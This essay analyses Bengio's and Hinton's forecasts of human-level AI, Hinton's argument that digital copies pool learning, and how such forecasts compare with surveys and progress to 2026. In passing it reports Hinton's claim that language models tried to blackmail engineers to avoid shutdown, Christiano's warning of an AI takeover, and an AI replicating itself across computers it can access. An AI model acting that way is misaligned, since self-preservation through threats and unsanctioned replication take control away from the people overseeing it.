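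where Δ₁ is the change proposed by the first copy, and so on. If the batches are the same size, this is the same change that a single copy would have made after going through all the batches together. The gain is in time. A training run that takes 1,000 copies 100 days would take one copy about 270 years. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, gives this pooling as the reason why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

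"Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said in May 2023, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. This slightly overstates how well the copies share what they learn. With 1,000 copies, each copy's proposed weight changes count for only a thousandth of the average, so a fact that appears in one batch barely changes the weights. Pooling works best for lessons that many batches share.

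The copies also have to stay similar. If two copies train separately for a long time, the same connection may end up doing a different job in each, and averaging the copies can ruin both. The problem is far worse for two people's brains, because no connection in one corresponds to any particular connection in the other, so even a perfect scan of a physicist's brain would not tell a surgeon which of your synapses to change to give you the physicist's knowledge.

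Pooling of this kind is routine during training, and Bengio cites research on distributed training to show that it works. It is the best-supported part of Hypothesis 2. But companies normally fix a model's weights before they release it, so the copies that talk to different users don't learn from one another's conversations. This helps explain how GPT-5 could score zero for storing new long-term memories. A company can use the conversations to train the next version, but that takes much longer than a weight update.

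### What fits through speech

People have to share knowledge less directly. Hinton told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in 2025, in an interview transcribed by Singju Post, that when someone speaks, the listener's brain adjusts its connections to make it more likely to produce the same next word. The listener learns little from hearing "chips" after "fish and", but more from hearing the less expected "cucumber". Hinton added that nobody knows for sure whether the brain works like this.

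A mortal computer would similarly have to learn from another by imitating its outputs. Hinton helped develop a version of this for digital networks, called distillation, in which a student network learns from the teacher network's probabilities as well as its answers. He compares this to an art teacher saying that a painting is a Titian but looks surprisingly like a Raphael, which tells a student more than the name alone. But even with such comments, a painting conveys very little of what the teacher knows.

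Bengio puts the information rate of speech at 39 bits per second. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, and the computer stores each one in 16 bits:

10¹² weights × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,000 years

A network link that carries 400 billion bits per second, a speed common in AI data centres, would transfer the same weights in 40 seconds, about ten billion times as fast as speech.

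This calculation exaggerates the advantage, because a bit of storage doesn't necessarily hold a bit of knowledge. In the interview excerpted as CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton himself talks of copies exchanging on the order of a trillion bits, which would take about 800 years to say aloud. Much of any weight update may also be redundant. Speech is more effective than its bit rate suggests, because speaker and listener already know many of the same things. Someone who hears "the bridge is closed" can plan a new route from four words. People can also write things down, and one textbook can teach a million readers.

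Even so, these corrections are too small to close the gap. If only one in a thousand of the bits in the trillion weights were worth passing on, saying those bits would still take 13 years without a break. In the announcement of the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton says that digital copies are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". At the speeds above, that would be true even if 99.9% of the bits were useless.

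### More knowledge in fewer connections

Hinton also argues that digital networks store knowledge better than brains do. In the 60 Minutes interview *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (CBS News, 2023), he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knows far more than any person. He concluded that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". He has put the difference in knowledge at a thousand times, according to Brown, and at 10,000 times on the MIT CBMM panel. With a hundredth of the connections, a chatbot would therefore hold between 100,000 and a million times as much knowledge per connection.

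These are impressions, since nobody has measured how much a person knows. They are also mainly about the kind of knowledge that people write down. A brain uses many of its connections to recognise faces, keep the body balanced and remember the person's own life, none of which would help the person match a chatbot on general knowledge.

A bigger problem for Hinton's conclusion is that the chatbot was trained on far more language than a person hears. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for eight hours every day would hear about half a billion words in 20 years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 20,000 times as much language. If the model ended up knowing between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as a person, it learned no more from each word than the person did, and probably less.

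The models' small number of connections has a similar explanation. A brain has 100 trillion connections and lives through about a billion seconds in its first 30 years, so it has about 100,000 connections per second of experience. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion weights, or one for about every 38 tokens it was trained on. The brain has ample capacity for its limited experience, while the model has to compress an enormous amount of text into comparatively few weights. Hinton's comparison is therefore good evidence that digital computers can absorb more in total, but it doesn't show that they would learn more than a brain from the same experience.

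### Learning from little data

Brains seem to do much better on that second test. LeCun told Rothman that any teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, whereas self-driving cars have required "hundreds of thousands of hours of training" and a map of the whole city. Children also learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, although the gap would be smaller if everything they see, hear and touch counted as data.

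Hinton answers that people have been making the wrong comparison. On the MIT CBMM panel, he said that they used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a neural network that knew nothing, and were impressed by how few examples the undergraduate needed. If you give a new task to an undergraduate and a trained language model, the difference is much smaller, because both start with a rich prior, a large stock of expectations about what is likely.

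Hinton has a point about new tasks, but the model's prior came from trillions of words of text. Much of the brain's prior came from evolution, in the form of inductive biases that Bengio thinks current AI lacks. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or less than a gigabyte, and only part of it concerns the brain. The trillion weights in the earlier calculation take up two terabytes. So whatever makes babies learn so quickly must be fairly compact, more like a good learning method than a library of facts. Language models have so far made up for its absence by training on large amounts of text. Learning from a few examples in a conversation also doesn't change a model's weights, so the model needs the examples again next time.

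However, poor data efficiency matters much less when software can be copied. If a company needs 200,000 hours of practice to train the software for 10,000 cars, that is 20 hours per car, the same as LeCun's teenager needs. The company can then copy the software to more cars without any further practice, whereas each new teenager needs another 20 hours. Brains still have the advantage when experience is scarce or expensive and copies can't collect it in parallel, as in responding to a kind of disaster that has happened only once.

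Existing digital systems need a lot of data, which is a good reason to doubt Hinton's suggestion that they may already have the better way of learning. Bengio's Hypothesis 2, by contrast, is about a computer that already has human-level learning abilities. If such a computer learned as much as a person from each hour of practice and could also pool the experience of 10,000 copies, it would be very strange if it didn't overtake people. The amount of data today's models need suggests that nobody has built this computer yet, which raises doubts about whether it is feasible in practice.

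### What the energy buys

By Bengio's figures, a cluster of 10,000 chips draws about a million watts and a brain about 12, a ratio of more than 80,000. But the cluster runs for months, while a person takes decades to grow up. A brain uses a little over 3,000 kilowatt-hours in 30 years, and in 100 days the cluster would use as much energy as about 760 such brains. The true number is probably a few thousand, because Bengio's figure works out to only 100 watts per chip, and the chips of the time drew several times that. If Hinton is right that the resulting model knows thousands of times more than one person, digital learning may not use much more energy per fact than a human upbringing.

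Energy limits how many copies of an AI can run. Bengio writes that an AI could replicate itself on an arbitrarily large number of computers "to which it has access", but each computer needs chips and electricity. Rothman observes that a human brain can run on oatmeal, so the world can support billions of brains.

Some researchers think that this favours mortal computation in the long run. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that human-level AI may need it, and cites climate change as a reason to want its advantages. Digital models have become far more capable since then, so mortal computation clearly isn't necessary for a wide range of abilities, though it could still be cheaper. If developers switched to it, Hypothesis 2 would lose much of its support, because a mortal AI couldn't copy itself to another chip or average its weights with another model's, even if it could think as well as a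 person on 30 watts.

### Whether more copies and more data mean more intelligence

Pooling gives a machine more knowledge, and copying lets it do more work at once. The "general cognitive superiority" in Hypothesis 2 sounds like more than either. Hinton connects knowledge to intelligence through analogy, which he considers a very important part of thinking. He told the MIT CBMM panel that most people see no connection between a compost heap and an atom bomb. He said that when he asked GPT-4 what the two have in common, it answered that both release energy faster as they release more of it.

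Someone who knows 10,000 times as many things has 100 million times as many pairs to compare, so a model could find analogies that no person knows enough to see. But most pairs have nothing interesting in common, so much of the skill is in choosing which ones to examine, and in this case Hinton had already chosen the pair.

On the same panel, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a different limit. He said AI could already extrapolate, as when DeepMind's AlphaGo found new strategies in the board game Go, but it could not have invented a game as good as Go. He doubted that the models of 2023 could come up with an important mathematical conjecture, though he expected later systems to manage it. AI has since proved conjectures that had resisted mathematicians for decades, so the models of 2026 do much more than recombine what they have read. However, proving someone else's conjecture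 is still more like finding a brilliant move in Go than inventing the game.

More copies also help only if they have different things to learn from. Hassabis compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution, a store that had built up before anyone needed it. Once a model has learned from all the useful text, having another thousand copies read it will add little. Pietro Perona, who works on computer vision at Caltech, argued that to understand causes, a machine also has to intervene in the world and see what happens. He thought no machine came close to even "a lousy biologist" at planning and interpreting experiments. Copies could run many experiments in parallel, but they would still have to wait for cell cultures to grow.

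In software, copies of a model can produce new experience by attempting tasks that a computer can check. This practice may help explain why, in Kaplan's figures, successive versions of Claude Sonnet became more capable even though they were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining.

If one copy of a model fails because it lacks a concept, 10,000 identical copies are likely to fail for the same reason, whereas 10,000 scientists have had different teachers and hold different opinions. Developers could train the copies separately to make them more varied, but the further their weights drift apart, the less averaging them helps.

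*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, treats copying and the trading of experiences separately from the quality of an AI's thought, and argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had much the same brains as the people they conquered. Smallpox and local allies complicate the example, since they contributed heavily to the conquest. But the general point is sound, because 10,000 copies of a competent hacker could do enormous damage even if none of them was more original than a person.

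## How Bengio and Hinton changed their estimates

Hinton's comparison of brains and digital computers explains why he expects machines to overtake people, but it doesn't include a date. He and Bengio based their estimates mainly on what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do. By mid-2023 both estimated 5 to 20 years, but for different kinds of AI, and Bengio was much more confident than Hinton.

The table lists Bengio's and Hinton's main estimates and one of LeCun's. The years are counted from the date of each statement. In 2023 Bengio and Hinton also described what they had believed before.

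| Date | Who | Kind of AI | Estimate | Earlier view | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Bengio | Dangerously intelligent AI | No number | – | Dismissive of fears |
| March 2023 | Hinton | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less | 20 to 50 years | "May be" |
| May 2023 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years | 30 to 50 years or longer | Low |
| June 2023 | Bengio | Superhuman AI | 5 to 20 years | 20 to 100 years | 95% |
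| July 2023 | Bengio | Human-level AI | A few years to a couple of decades | A few decades to a century | "Plausible" |
| August 2023 | Bengio | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years | Decades to centuries | 90% |
| October 2024 | LeCun | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer | – | No figure |
| December 2024 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years, corrected to 4 to 19 | – | 50% |
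| April 2025 | Hinton | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 years | – | "A good chance" of 10 years or less |
| January 2026 | Hinton | Superintelligence | About 10 years | – | No figure |
| May 2026 | Hinton | AI better than the best mathematicians | Within 10 years | – | No figure |
| May 2026 | Hinton | AI on Einstein's level | Within about 20 years | – | No figure |
| November 2026 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | Within 10 years | – | "Perhaps" |

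Every figure in the "earlier view" column is a recollection from 2023, and the recollections vary. Hinton recalled the low end of his earlier estimate as 20 years in March and 30 years in May. Bengio recalled the high end of his as one century in June and several centuries in August. Both men clearly shortened their estimates, but the size of the change depends on which recollection one uses.

### What Bengio thought was missing

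In January 2016 Bengio thought that people who feared rapid progress misunderstood the field. When Knight (2016) asked him in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", in Elon Musk's words, Bengio replied that nobody had found a magical recipe and that learning machines improve "very, very slowly", in specialised ways. He said he used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity".

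Bengio gave no number of years, but he named the unsolved problems. Computers needed people to label their training examples, which is not how humans or animals learn, so researchers were "missing something big". Machines also couldn't read a paragraph and answer any question about it as a human would, and he thought they were still far from doing so. Someone would also have to combine deep learning with reasoning and logic.

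By early 2023 language models had made great progress on two of these problems, and the main one left was reasoning. The models learn from raw text without human labels, because each prediction can be checked against the next word in the text. ChatGPT could also answer most questions about a paragraph much as a person would. So when Bengio changed his mind, he was responding to progress on problems he had named seven years earlier.

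In his August 2023 post, Bengio wrote that when ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures, and those he found suggested to him that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, he was increasingly impressed. He concluded, to his surprise, that the best systems had mostly mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to be indistinguishable from a human in a text conversation. ChatGPT still made up facts and contradicted itself, but most of the time it at least appeared to reason.

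Then GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power and trained for longer, or on more or better data. This was an informed guess, since OpenAI had not published the design. If he was right, the improvement counted against arguments in his own papers that deliberate reasoning would require new ingredients. It also made the remaining work easier to schedule, because companies could make progress by buying more computing power instead of waiting for a discovery.

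Bengio's last reason came from his own laboratory, where he had worked for more than two years on a new way to train large neural networks that might supply the missing reasoning. He told the Senate that this work led him to believe researchers could be close to a breakthrough. Outsiders could not easily check this, and scientists tend to be hopeful about their own projects. However, he had no obvious motive to want this conclusion, since it led him to question the value of his life's work.

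In the June FAQ, Bengio considers the objection that AI research is like climbing a mountain and finding a higher one behind it. He calls this "very true", but answers that nobody knows whether another major obstacle exists, that companies are spending billions of dollars on the known ones, and that prudence is wise when the stakes are so high. His answer is a good reason to prepare for early dates, but it doesn't support the late end of his range. Someone who can't tell whether a major obstacle remains should give more than a few percent probability to superhuman AI taking longer than 20 years.

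Bengio's beliefs about the brain had not changed. For most of his career he had worked on the hypothesis that a few simple principles may explain intelligence in both brains and machines. In 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI whose goals differ from theirs. He understood the argument but still felt good about his research, partly because he thought the danger was far off. After revising his timeline in 2023, he signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He did so partly because of the new timeline and partly because he had come to see how bad actors might exploit such systems.

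### What moved Hinton

ChatGPT's reasoning surprised Hinton too. According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, it could explain why the jokes he gave it were funny, and it solved his brain teasers. He said that this was far more reasoning than people had thought possible a few years earlier. In early May 2023 he told the BBC that GPT-4 knew far more than any person and could already do simple reasoning, though not as well as people (Fortune, 2023). He expected it to improve "quite fast" because progress had been so rapid.

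Hinton's sudden switch was about more than timing. The newsletter Ben's Bites quotes him as saying that it concerned "whether these things are going to be more intelligent than us". His hardware argument is relevant to that question, because someone who thinks that brains learn better than computers can expect AI to keep improving and still doubt that it will overtake people. By late 2024, however, he described his old view only in terms of timing, saying he had believed that superintelligence was "a long way off".

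Hinton first revised his estimate publicly in March 2023, when he told CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. O Voo do Corvo's blog post *Geoffrey Hinton warnings* (2026) quotes him as saying that such AI could bring changes "comparable in scale with the industrial revolution or electricity". In early May he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, but without much confidence, and that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people.

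Bengio gave 90% or 95% for a range of dates in which Hinton had little confidence. This is surprising because, by Bengio's account, it was Hinton who thought the ingredients for human-level AI were probably already known, which would be a reason to be more confident about the date. The difference may be one of temperament, or Bengio may have relied on his own research to supply the missing ingredients.

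The two revisions also aren't independent evidence. Bengio and Hinton reacted to the same two products within a few months of each other, and Bengio drew on Hinton's Cambridge lecture when he explained his concerns, so both may have misjudged in the same way how much a chatbot's fluency implies about the rest of intelligence.

### How big the change was

An interval such as "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence" leaves open how likely each year is. The simplest reading spreads the 90% evenly over the 15 years and puts 5% on each side. Each year from 5 to 20 then has a 6% chance, and the chance that human-level AI arrives within 10 years is

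5% + 5 × 6% = 35%.

Bengio gave no confidence level for his old range of 20 to 100 years. If he was also 90% confident in it, with a 5% chance of a shorter time and a 5% chance of a longer one, the two ranges compare as follows.

| AI arrives within | Old range (20 to 100 years) | New range (5 to 20 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Less than 5% | 5% |
| 10 years | At most 5% | 35% |
| 15 years | At most 5% | 65% |
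| 20 years | 5% | 95% |
| 60 years | 50% | More than 95% |

The median, the time by which arrival is as likely as not, falls from 60 years to 12.5. Using June's 95% instead of August's 90% barely changes the result, giving a 34% chance of arrival within 10 years.

The assumption of an even spread matters more. People often think about timelines in proportions, treating the step from 5 years to 10 as equal to the step from 10 to 20. If the 90% is spread that way, half of it falls between years 5 and 10, and the chance of arrival within 10 years is 50%. Bengio's statement is compatible with any figure from 5% to 95%.

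Bayes' theorem shows how strong the new evidence would have to be to justify the change. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. For arrival within 10 years, the odds go from 1:19 at most to 35:65, so the evidence has to be at least ten times as probable if AI will arrive that soon as if it won't. For arrival within 20 years, the odds go from 1:19 to 19:1, which requires a ratio of 19 × 19 = 361.

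A ratio of ten is defensible, because a machine that masters language and starts to reason is much less surprising if human-level AI is close. But 361 is very hard to believe, because machines can master a difficult skill long before they master the rest. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when human-level AI was still far off. Language is a much broader skill than chess, but an AI as fluent as ChatGPT in 2023 doesn't seem 361 times less likely if AI won't match people at most tasks until 2050 than if human-level AI is close.

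So Bengio's old range probably gave too low a chance of AI arriving within 20 years, or his new one gives too high a chance. If he would really have given 25% for arrival within 20 years before ChatGPT, the required ratio falls to 57, which is still high. He had other evidence, including his own research and the money flowing into AI, but it probably doesn't make up the difference.

This problem mostly affects the far end of the range, but Bengio's call for urgent policy depends on the near end. In the testimony, he said that the arrival of human-level AI within about five years was especially worrying because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need much longer to prepare. He can still make that argument if he accepts a much larger chance that human-level AI will take 30 or 50 years.

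### The same range with different odds

Hinton gave his clearest probability on 6 December 2024, while he was in Stockholm to receive the Nobel Prize in Physics. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he guesses there is "a good chance, a 50% chance" that AI will become smarter than people in between 5 and 20 years. He adds that it might take much longer or just possibly come a bit sooner.

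Bengio had given 90% for the same span of years. If Hinton's 50% is also spread evenly, each year from 5 to 20 has a 3.3% chance, and years 5 to 10 together have about 17%. Adding a few percent for the first five years gives about a 20% chance of AI smarter than people within 10 years, compared with 35% on the same reading of Bengio's estimate. Some of the gap may be because Hinton's estimate was for AI smarter than people and Bengio's was for AI that matches them, which is no harder to build. Hinton also said that AI smarter than people was "quite likely" within 20 years, which sounds like more than 50%, so his figure may understate what he believed.

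He then remembered that 5 to 20 years had been his guess a year earlier, and changed it to between 4 and 19. He was only allowing for the year that had passed, since 5 to 20 years from the end of 2023 and 4 to 19 years from the end of 2024 both run from late 2028 to late 2043.

Hinton repeated the 4-to-19-year range to CBS in April 2025. Its upper end, 2044, was no earlier than the 2043 implied by his March 2023 estimate of 20 years or less, though the marketing news site PPC Land called the range a "significant acceleration" compared with his view of two years before. The more important remark in that interview was that there was "a good chance" superintelligence would arrive in 10 years or less. In Stockholm he had equated "a good chance" with 50%. If he meant the same thing in April, his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within 10 years had more than doubled in under five months,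 while the ends of his range had hardly moved.

Hinton said he changed his estimate because AI had developed even faster than he expected. He singled out agents, which he considers more dangerous than systems that only answer questions "because they can do things in the world". Reports of the interview differ on what the 10 years refers to. PPC Land says superintelligence, and Fortune says artificial general intelligence with humanlike abilities. These are very different forecasts to anyone who expects a long gap between the two.

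### Hinton's statements in 2026

In January 2026 Hinton told BBC Newsnight that he expected superintelligence in roughly 10 years, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). He added that quite a few reasonable experts expected it in the next few years and almost all expected it within 20. His estimate points to around early 2036, which is about the same time as the median of Bengio's August 2023 estimate if Bengio's probability is spread evenly over his range.

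Hinton said on Newsnight that ten years earlier people, himself included, would have laughed at the idea that an AI would soon answer any question like "a not very good expert". He argued that if progress continues at the same pace, even without speeding up, another ten years should bring abilities that sound crazy now. This is a good reason to expect large changes, but it doesn't show that they will amount to superintelligence, because nobody knows how much progress at that pace superintelligence would require.

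Hinton also admitted that one of his forecasts had been too early. In 2016, when Bengio was playing down the pace of progress, Hinton had predicted that AI would read all medical scans within five years. He now said he had been off by a factor of two, or maybe three.

In late May, at a technology conference in New York, he predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. He expected AI to take longer to match Albert Einstein, "maybe not in the next few years" but within about 20 years. These predictions don't replace his January estimate, because an AI could surpass every mathematician without being smarter than people in every field. The Einstein remark is harder to reconcile with superintelligence in about 10 years, since a superintelligence should be at least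 as good at physics as Einstein.

That morning, an AI had proved one of Paul Erdős's mathematical theorems using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. Hinton explained that in mathematics an AI can propose conjectures, test them and learn from its failures, much as AlphaGo improved by generating its own games. He thinks language models can do something similar with their beliefs:

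1. The model reasons from some of its beliefs to a new conclusion.
2. The conclusion contradicts something else it believes.
3. The contradiction shows that something is wrong, so training can use it as a signal to correct the model.

Hinton concluded that language models could become "hugely smarter without a lot more data". If so, running out of useful text would matter much less. But a contradiction doesn't show which belief is false, and consistent beliefs can still be wrong. A proof checker can settle whether a mathematical proof is valid, but testing a belief in biology may require an experiment. Hinton's idea is therefore a better reason to expect early success in mathematics than in every field at once, which fits the order of his two predictions.

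Some of Hinton's later statements concern how long people have to prepare. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarises an interview of 6 October in which he said there might be only a year or two left to get regulation and safety testing ready. *We're creating alien beings* (Constantin, 2026) reports a Guardian interview, published a week later, in which he said that "we only have a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" people are creating. Neither remark means he expects superintelligence by 2028. Even if it is 10 years away, governments have to start soon if they need most of that time to write laws and build institutions.

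Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Hinton answered in the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. This is a fair defence of his warnings about extinction, which he has given a 10% to 20% chance, but not of his timelines, which are predictions and can turn out wrong.

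Estimates of AI risk are a poor guide to timelines. *Čuveni nobelovac* (Benčić, 2026) reports that Hinton, on Newsnight, called a 10% risk of human extinction from AI within ten years a not unreasonable estimate. Anyone who accepts that figure must give at least a 10% chance that AI capable of causing extinction will exist within ten years, but could give 15% or 90%, depending on how dangerous they think such an AI would be. *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence* (Williams, 2026) relays another warning that AI could cause a large accident within a year, such as a temporary blackout of an electricity grid. An AI could cause such an accident without being as intelligent as a person.

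In November the Danish newspaper B.T. ran a headline about Hinton, saying that a Nobel-winning professor was warning AI would kill us in three years. The figure came from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026) reports in *Sock puppets* that Hinton introduced Christiano at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months. Hinton said only that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

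*Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) quotes Hinton giving a different number. He said he had been telling people that AI would become smarter than us, perhaps within 10 years. Then he went to Christiano's lectures and heard that it might happen in the next 18 months, which he found frightening. He clearly took Christiano seriously, but he presented the 18 months as someone else's estimate.

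*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Hinton and Bengio joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. If that happens, Hinton's January extrapolation from the past ten years would give dates that are too late.

### LeCun's dissent

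Bengio told the Senate that LeCun shared the new estimate, and LeCun's statements partly support this. In October 2024, LeCun wrote on X that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and said this didn't conflict with OpenAI head Sam Altman's forecast of several thousand days. He added that human-level AI could take much longer, and that it wouldn't arrive in the next year or two.

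LeCun's central guess therefore falls inside Bengio's range and may be earlier than Bengio's median. They differ on the chance that human-level AI will take more than 20 years. Bengio's August estimate puts it at only about 5%, while LeCun's warning that things in AI almost always take longer than people expect suggests a higher figure. LeCun's view is easier to defend here, for the same reason that a likelihood ratio of 361 is hard to believe.

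LeCun's post doesn't confirm that he had revised his estimate, as Bengio said all three of them had. Confirming that would require an earlier, longer estimate from him. LeCun didn't react to ChatGPT as the others did. In early 2023, while Bengio was becoming more and more impressed by it, LeCun wrote that AI would have to reach the level of a cat or a dog before it reached ours, and that researchers were "nowhere near that". He thought a house cat understood the world better than any language model.

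Bengio and LeCun both thought, by Bengio's account, that reasoning was missing, and each was working on his own way to supply it. Bengio saw GPT-4's progress as a sign that the gap was closing. LeCun thought language models were the wrong approach, because text leaves out most of what an animal learns by watching and acting. His timeline therefore depends heavily on the progress of his work on world models, much as Bengio's depended on work in his own laboratory.

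Hinton disagrees with LeCun mainly about danger. At an event in July 2025, Hinton rejected LeCun's optimism, saying that language models had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). LeCun could accept Hinton's 10-year estimate for superintelligence without becoming more worried, because he expects engineers to design AI systems that stay under human control.

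## How the estimates compare with AI progress up to 2026

Bengio and Hinton's range of five to 20 years from mid-2023 runs from mid-2028 to mid-2043. As of December 2026, that period has not started, so it is too early to tell whether they expected human-level AI too soon. Their estimates could already have proved wrong only if human-level AI is here now, which would mean they expected it too late.

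If human-level AI hasn't arrived yet, that is hardly evidence for or against Bengio's and Hinton's estimates. With its probability spread evenly, Bengio's August 2023 estimate gave human-level AI about a 3.5% chance of arriving in the three and a half years that have now passed. Ruling those years out makes its arrival in any later year only about 4% more likely than before (1 ÷ 0.965). More useful evidence comes from how other AI forecasts turned out and how close current systems are to human level.

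### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's best-known forecast was wrong. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was obvious to him that deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than when Hinton made his prediction. They used AI to help analyse images, but they also advised other doctors and talked to patients. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He later admitted he was off by a factor of two or three, which moves his predicted date to between 2026 and 2031. If his 2023 estimate of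 5 to 20 years were off by the same factor, it would become 10 to 60 years.

One bad forecast is not enough to justify that correction. But Hinton had judged a whole job by the part that deep learning was good at, and a forecast of human-level AI can go wrong in the same way.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, lists five forecasts as settled by September 2026. Only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were the radiologist forecast, Anthropic's Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is a poor guide to forecasters in general. Still,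 three of the four misses were about AI doing people's jobs, while the forecast that came true was about an exam.

### Sixty years of predictions

People have been predicting human-level AI since about 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date. More than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

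They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The clustering is still a reason for suspicion, because twenty years is near enough to be interesting but far enough away that few people will remember the prediction. Bengio's and Hinton's range also ends at twenty years. But most of those earlier predictors had no machine that could hold a conversation, so their failures are weak evidence about forecasts from people who did.

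### What AI researchers expect

Surveys avoid some of this problem because they include researchers who would never announce a date in public. In the best-known series, researchers estimate when high-level machine intelligence will exist. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is much harder than matching people at most cognitive tasks, since it includes plumbing and surgery.

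| Survey | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2058 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which covers the 2019 survey, reports that the combined forecast of researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved later, from 2062 to 2076. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the overall forecast date moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts ran those two surveys 14 months apart, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in between.

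The drop suggests that Bengio and Hinton were not unusual in changing their minds, but it doesn't independently confirm that they were right to. The researchers answered in October 2023, after seeing the same two products and having months to hear the two men's warnings. The sample also changed, from about 700 people at two conferences to 2,778 from six conferences and journals.

Even after the drop, the researchers expected a much longer wait than Bengio did. They put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, while his August 2023 estimate implies about 95% by 2043. Their milestone was harder, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

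The survey dates are also less exact than they look. AI Impacts asked a separate group of participants when every *occupation* would become fully automatable, and their 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. A 69-year difference between the answers to such similar questions means that many participants were reacting to the wording.

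The analysis adds more uncertainty. Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that researchers then have to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves into one. Both steps require judgement, and different choices give different dates.

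Newer surveys have not produced a consensus on earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). In April and May 2026, it asked them when AI would outperform top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a human costs. The median answer was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could want that whether they expect human-level AI in five years or in 30.

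### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

The LEAP panel's date deserves some scepticism, because most forecasters have underestimated AI progress over shorter periods. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Allowing six to 18 months for what the leaders expected in six would have produced a good forecast.

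| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
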